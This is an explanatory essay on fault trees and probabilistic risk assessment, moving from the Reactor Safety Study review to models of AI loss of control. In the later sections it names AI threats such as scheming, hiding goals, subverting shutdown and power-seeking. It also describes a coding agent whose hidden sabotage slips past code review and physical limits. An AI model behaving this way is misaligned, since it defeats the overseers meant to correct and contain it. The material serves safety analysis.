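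Some games assume that the attacker tries to do the greatest possible damage. According to the National Academies report, the defender does better than such a game predicts if the real attacker wants something else. The worst case is therefore an upper bound on the loss, provided that the model includes the right attacks, but planning for it can mean paying for protection against an attacker who may not exist.

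A company can consider the worst case without letting it dictate the budget by comparing defences against several named attackers. In the payoff example, snapshots limit the expected loss to $12,000 if the attacker wants to delete records, but leave it at $60,000 if the attacker wants to steal them. Hardening both routes gives an expected loss of $30,000 in either case, so a company that considered only the worst case would choose it. Snapshots have the lower average loss if more than about five attackers in eight want to delete records. The company may not know the exact proportion, but it can probably judge whether deletion or theft is the greater threat.

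## Judging a finished analysis

A board member, insurer or regulator usually sees only the finished tree and its result. For the database agent, that might be a one-page diagram and a probability of 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ per action. Eight questions are enough for a first review. They are ordered to save effort, since checking the inputs is pointless if the tree has the wrong top event.

1. Is the top event measurable? Two people who read the same incident report should agree on whether the incident counts, and the probability should have a unit.
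2. What is outside the boundary? The database tree excludes attackers, for example, so 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ isn't the probability that the company loses data. The exclusions should appear next to the number.
3. Which branches are missing? A reviewer can trace several real incidents through the tree and look for routes to the top event that avoid every check. A judge that times out, for example, has no place in the six-event database tree.
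4. Where did the analyst assume independence? Each AND gate is a multiplication that someone should be able to justify. A quick test is to replace the product with the smallest of its inputs, which for the database agent's three checks gives 5.1 top events a year instead of 0.165.
5. Where did each probability come from? Acceptable answers include a count of failures and trials, an operating record, or a named expert's judgement, with the date and the version of the system. The reviewer should also recompute the largest cut set by hand. If the document doesn't contain enough information for that, other reviewers probably haven't checked it either.
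6. Did the analyst carry the ranges through to the result? A result with a much narrower range than its inputs deserves suspicion, because the analyst may have assumed that errors in the inputs cancel out.
7. Did the analyst treat chosen faults as random? An event that someone could cause on purpose needs a specified attacker instead of a frequency.
8. Has anyone compared the result with incidents?

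When a top event is rare, a record without one is weak evidence about whether the analysis is right. The database agent has an 85% chance of getting through its first year without a top event in the baseline tree and a 65% chance with dependent judges, so such a year barely helps to distinguish the two. Near misses are more informative. About 3.3 harmful changes a year should get past every check in the baseline tree, and about 8.5 with dependent judges, including those that engineers later reverse. If the company finds nine in the first year, the baseline tree is probably wrong, since it gives less than a 1% chance of nine or more.

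### What reviewers found in the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 went through a review like this. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen proposed in 1972 to calculate and add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. The results sounded precise. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) recalled that its press release for the study put a nearby resident's chance of a fatal injury in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year.

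Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary, and in 1977 the commission appointed seven reviewers to examine it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, common-cause failures that nobody could quantify, and questionable statistics, including the "invention and use of wrong statistical methods".

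Some of the errors the reviewers found made reactors look safer than they were, and others made them look more dangerous. Weak treatment of common causes probably lowered the risk estimates. Cautious regulatory assumptions raised them, and so did leaving out operators' ability to improvise, which had helped during an accident at the Browns Ferry plant. The reviewers could not judge which errors were larger. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

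In their review, Lewis and colleagues were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. They considered it impossible in principle to prove a tree complete, and asked instead for reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. They also found it very difficult to follow any calculation through the report, which had made peer review just as hard.

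Yet they judged the method sound and recommended that the commission use it more widely and at a faster pace. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than the limit set by experience. That limit is loose. For example, 300 reactor-years without a melt would rule out only rates above about 1 in 100 a year.

The commission accepted the criticism in January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but not to estimate absolute failure probabilities without adequate data. The comparisons were valuable. The study had identified disturbances to normal operation, small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and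 colleagues complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this. All three were involved in the accident at Three Mile Island, two months after the commission's statement.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* later estimated that the study's mean risk estimate was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

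### An early tree for AI catastrophe

Similar problems arise when analysts apply these methods to loss of control over AI, where there is much less data. An early attempt, ASI-PATH, predates language-model agents. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold:

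- Such an AI is possible through repeated self-improvement.
- People build a "seed" AI that can begin the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the parameters were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. They also marked gaps in the tree's structure by ending several branches in a catch-all event such as "other seed AI" and by labelling a gate "AND/OR?" when they did not know which type it should be.

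The choice of gate can matter more than any of the inputs. For example, it is unclear whether an AND or an OR gate should join the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into the seed AI, and better estimates of how often each measure fails would not resolve this. Suppose each fails half the time, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, the gate is an AND and the probability that the AI is unsafe is about 6%. If safety requires all four, the gate is an OR and the probability is about 94%.

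The top event is also hard to measure. Barrett and Baum deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" undefined, and they assume for their model that losing control to a superintelligence would not in itself be a catastrophe. Their tree therefore can't be compared directly with one whose top event is loss of control.

### A bow-tie with numbers

A study from June 2026 estimates the probability that humans will lose control by 2070 of advanced AI with "autonomous strategic agency". It uses a bow-tie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left leads to this top event and an event tree on the right leads from it to the consequences. The diagram has six threats and six consequences, with two or three barriers on each path.

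The analysts took the inputs from expert surveys and other literature. They gave each input a triangular distribution, defined by a lowest, most likely and highest value, and ran 1,000 simulations. For each threat, the model multiplies a starting probability by the failure probabilities of the barriers. It then adds the six products. The most likely values give:

| Threat | Starting probability | Barrier failure probabilities | Product |
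|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Seeking power and resources | 0.18 | 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 | 2.0% |
| Pretending to share human goals | 0.20 | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Values that people can no longer correct | 0.12 | 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverting shutdown | 0.14 | 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 | 2.2% |
| Malicious use by people | 0.10 | 0.45 × 0.55 | 2.5% |
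| Total | | | 12.4% |

The simulations gave a median of 12.8%, slightly higher because some ranges extend further up than down. The 90% interval was 11.3% to 14.4%.

Adding the products assumes that no two threats cause loss of control together. This is implausible, since a single AI could seek power, hide its goals and resist shutdown. But the assumption has little effect on the total unless the overlap is large. The total would be 11.8% if the six paths were independent, and 2.7%, the largest single product, if they overlapped completely.

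Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities matters more. It assumes that the barriers fail independently, but an AI that can deceive the people training it may also be able to deceive the people monitoring it. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their separate probabilities allow, the total would be 38%. Multiplying also makes threats with more listed barriers look less likely. Malicious use has the lowest starting probability but the second-largest product, because it is the only threat with just two barriers. Adding a third that failed half the time would halve its product.

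The interval is narrow for a similar reason. The simulation draws each of the 23 inputs on the left side independently, so high values for some usually offset low values for others. It even draws separate values for the same barrier when it appears on several paths. If the errors were all in the same direction, the same triangular ranges would give a 90% interval of roughly 6% to 23%. The narrow interval therefore largely reflects the assumption that errors are unrelated, though the analysts describe it as a sign of robustness under the model's assumptions.

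The inputs could plausibly share errors because they come from a small group of sources and the analysts inferred many of the values themselves. The analysts often note that they have no direct quotation for a range. Some of the sources estimate the final outcome rather than the input. For example, the analysts use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI as part of the support for the starting probability of runaway self-improvement, before any barrier has acted. They later cite the result's agreement with expert estimates, but some of the same experts had supplied the inputs.

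The analysts also varied groups of inputs to see which affected the result most. Setting all the starting probabilities to their lowest values gave a result of 8.2%, and setting them to their highest gave 17.9%. Techniques for keeping increasingly capable AI aligned with human intentions had the next largest effect, changing the result by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. International governance and shutdown mechanisms each changed it by 5% to 6%, and access controls by about 4%. The analysts did not test limits on computing power and model size as a group, although these appear on three of the six paths. The published ranges imply a change of about 11.5%, which would put these limits ahead of alignment techniques.

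The severity result has a more serious problem. The study reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, given that loss of control has occurred, and cites this as evidence that mitigation usually works. But the formula already multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% probability of losing control. Dividing by that probability gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds consequences that can occur together. The model therefore does not show that loss of control would usually be mild.

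A reader can find these problems only because the study publishes its inputs and formulas, which makes it much easier to check than the Reactor Safety Study was.

### The case against using fault trees

The same month, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered fault trees and bow-ties for loss of control and set them aside. They study a narrower subject, an AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A company could test much of this in a drill, but it could not test for "autonomous strategic agency" that way.

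They object to fault trees because the method traces harm to failures of individual parts, so it can miss hazards that arise when working parts interact. It also assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also reject quantification because there is no established way to divide loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply inputs.

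Carlucci and colleagues instead use STPA and two related methods, one that looks for gaps in a planned control structure and one that looks for ways ordinary variation in people's work can weaken safeguards. They applied the gap-finding method to a generic company reconstructed from public documents and found about 50 gaps. For example, the documents named a controller who could expand an agent's deployment but none who could reduce it, and no one with the authority to pause or restrict deployment. The company may have such people without disclosing them.

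A fault tree can include a component that works correctly at the wrong time, as the drawbridge example showed, so the objection about individual parts is too strong. The objection about gradual change is better. If reviewers read a little less of the agent's code each month, the fault has no starting date, and a fixed miss rate hides the trend.

Avoiding numbers also has a drawback, because a company with 50 gaps needs to know which to close first. Some of the findings could go into a calculation. For instance, Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with an agent's actions. If irreversible damage takes 10 minutes on average, with exponentially distributed times, there is a 95% chance that it occurs before the monitor responds. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably find different hazards, so their methods depend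 on judgement too.

### Broad bands and several models

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, agree with much of this criticism but still use numerical estimates. They accept that a neural network, unlike a power grid, can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. They also warn that an AI system may discover and exploit ways of failing that the diagram omits.

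The method starts from a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, rather than a list of familiar accidents. Assessors trace paths forwards from these features to harm, and backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

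Probability bands make it harder to present a guess as a measurement, but the uncertainty grows quickly when an analyst multiplies them. If three steps each have a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the product is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. That range may be enough to rank the risk against others, but not to decide whether it meets a limit of 1 in 100,000.

A workshop of 22 experts reached a similar position. Their report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), observes that most current models assume that parameters are independent, usually without justification. Five parameters have 10 possible pairwise correlations, and ten parameters have 45. The 23 inputs on the left side of the bow-tie have 253, and the simulation sets them all to zero.

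Jackson and colleagues also warn that models covering only some scenarios may give lower bounds on the total risk. The bow-tie would give a lower bound if its inputs were accurate, but if they are too high, even an incomplete model can overestimate the risk. The usual check is to compare predictions with outcomes, but there are no outcomes for catastrophic AI risks, so the report suggests testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's estimate for that step.

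The workshop also suggested building several models with different structures. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the same safeguard as more valuable, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. The commission gave its staff similar advice in 1979. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models take their inputs from the same surveys. It also can't support every decision. A lower bound may be enough to choose between safeguards, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound.

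Sean Fillingham and Jakub Kryś contributed to the workshop report and also worked on the paper by Carlucci and colleagues, so the two positions do not come from opposing groups.

### Dividing a tolerable probability

An analyst can also use a tree in reverse, by starting with a tolerable probability for the top event and dividing it among the branches. Each branch then has a budget that its designers must show they can meet. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, did this in an exercise about a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. (This is Stephen Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of ASI-PATH.)

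RobotCorp, a fictional company, makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write some of the software. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

```
Unacceptable harm: 1 in 10,000
├─ With human malice: 1 in 20,000
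└─ Without human malice: 1 in 20,000
   ├─ The agent makes a mistake: 1 in 40,000
   └─ The agent schemes: 1 in 40,000
      ├─ Through the robots' software
      └─ Through the company's other systems
```

Scheming here means covertly and intentionally pursuing a goal that conflicts with the company's. Barrett and colleagues assign each harm to exactly one branch, by its main cause, so that they can add the budgets. They haven't yet tested this rule on harms with mixed causes. The sum is still a valid upper limit if some harms fall into two branches, but not if any harm falls into none.

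The first of the eight questions reveals a mismatch between the claim, which covers three months, and the definition, which counts harm over the lifetime of the products. A robot that receives sabotaged code in the second month might injure people five years later, and it isn't clear whether those injuries would count.

The budget is incomplete. Three quarters of the total goes to the branches for malice and mistakes, which the exercise leaves to separate safety cases. Barrett and colleagues have not set the split between the two kinds of scheming, but the branch for the robots' software uses the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the company's other systems. They also acknowledge that the original target of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation.

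Direct testing could not support 1 in 40,000. By the rule of three, the company would need about 120,000 three-month periods without harm, or 30,000 years. The argument therefore has to combine evidence about separate protections. One is code review, and another is a set of physical limits on the robots that software can't override. (A third claims that the agent is incapable of scheming, but Barrett and colleagues expect to drop it.)

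Suppose the agent attempts sabotage once during the three months. If code review misses 1 attempt in 200, and the physical limits fail to contain 1 in 200 of those, the chance of harm is 1 in 40,000. Supporting each of these two failure rates would take only about 600 tests without a failure. But the calculation works only if the physical limits are as effective against code that reviewers miss as against other code. A scheming agent might write code that looks harmless and keeps the robot within its speed limit, but moves the robot's arm when someone is close by. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of harm to about 1 in 4,000.

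Barrett and colleagues propose planting sabotaged changes to measure how many the review catches. They specify an opponent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the review process and can spread an attack over many changes. They haven't yet set a required catch rate, and most of the evidence for the controls is still "to be gathered". Even a good result would apply only to saboteurs no more skilled than the testers, and to the tested versions of the agent and the review.

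For these reasons, Barrett and colleagues changed the decision the safety case has to support. RobotCorp would first decide whether to pay for more controls and tests, and would consider deployment later. An unproven budget is acceptable for the first decision because it shows which tests RobotCorp would have to pay for. If the 1 in 40,000 figure later appears in the case for deployment, a reviewer should ask for the results of those tests.
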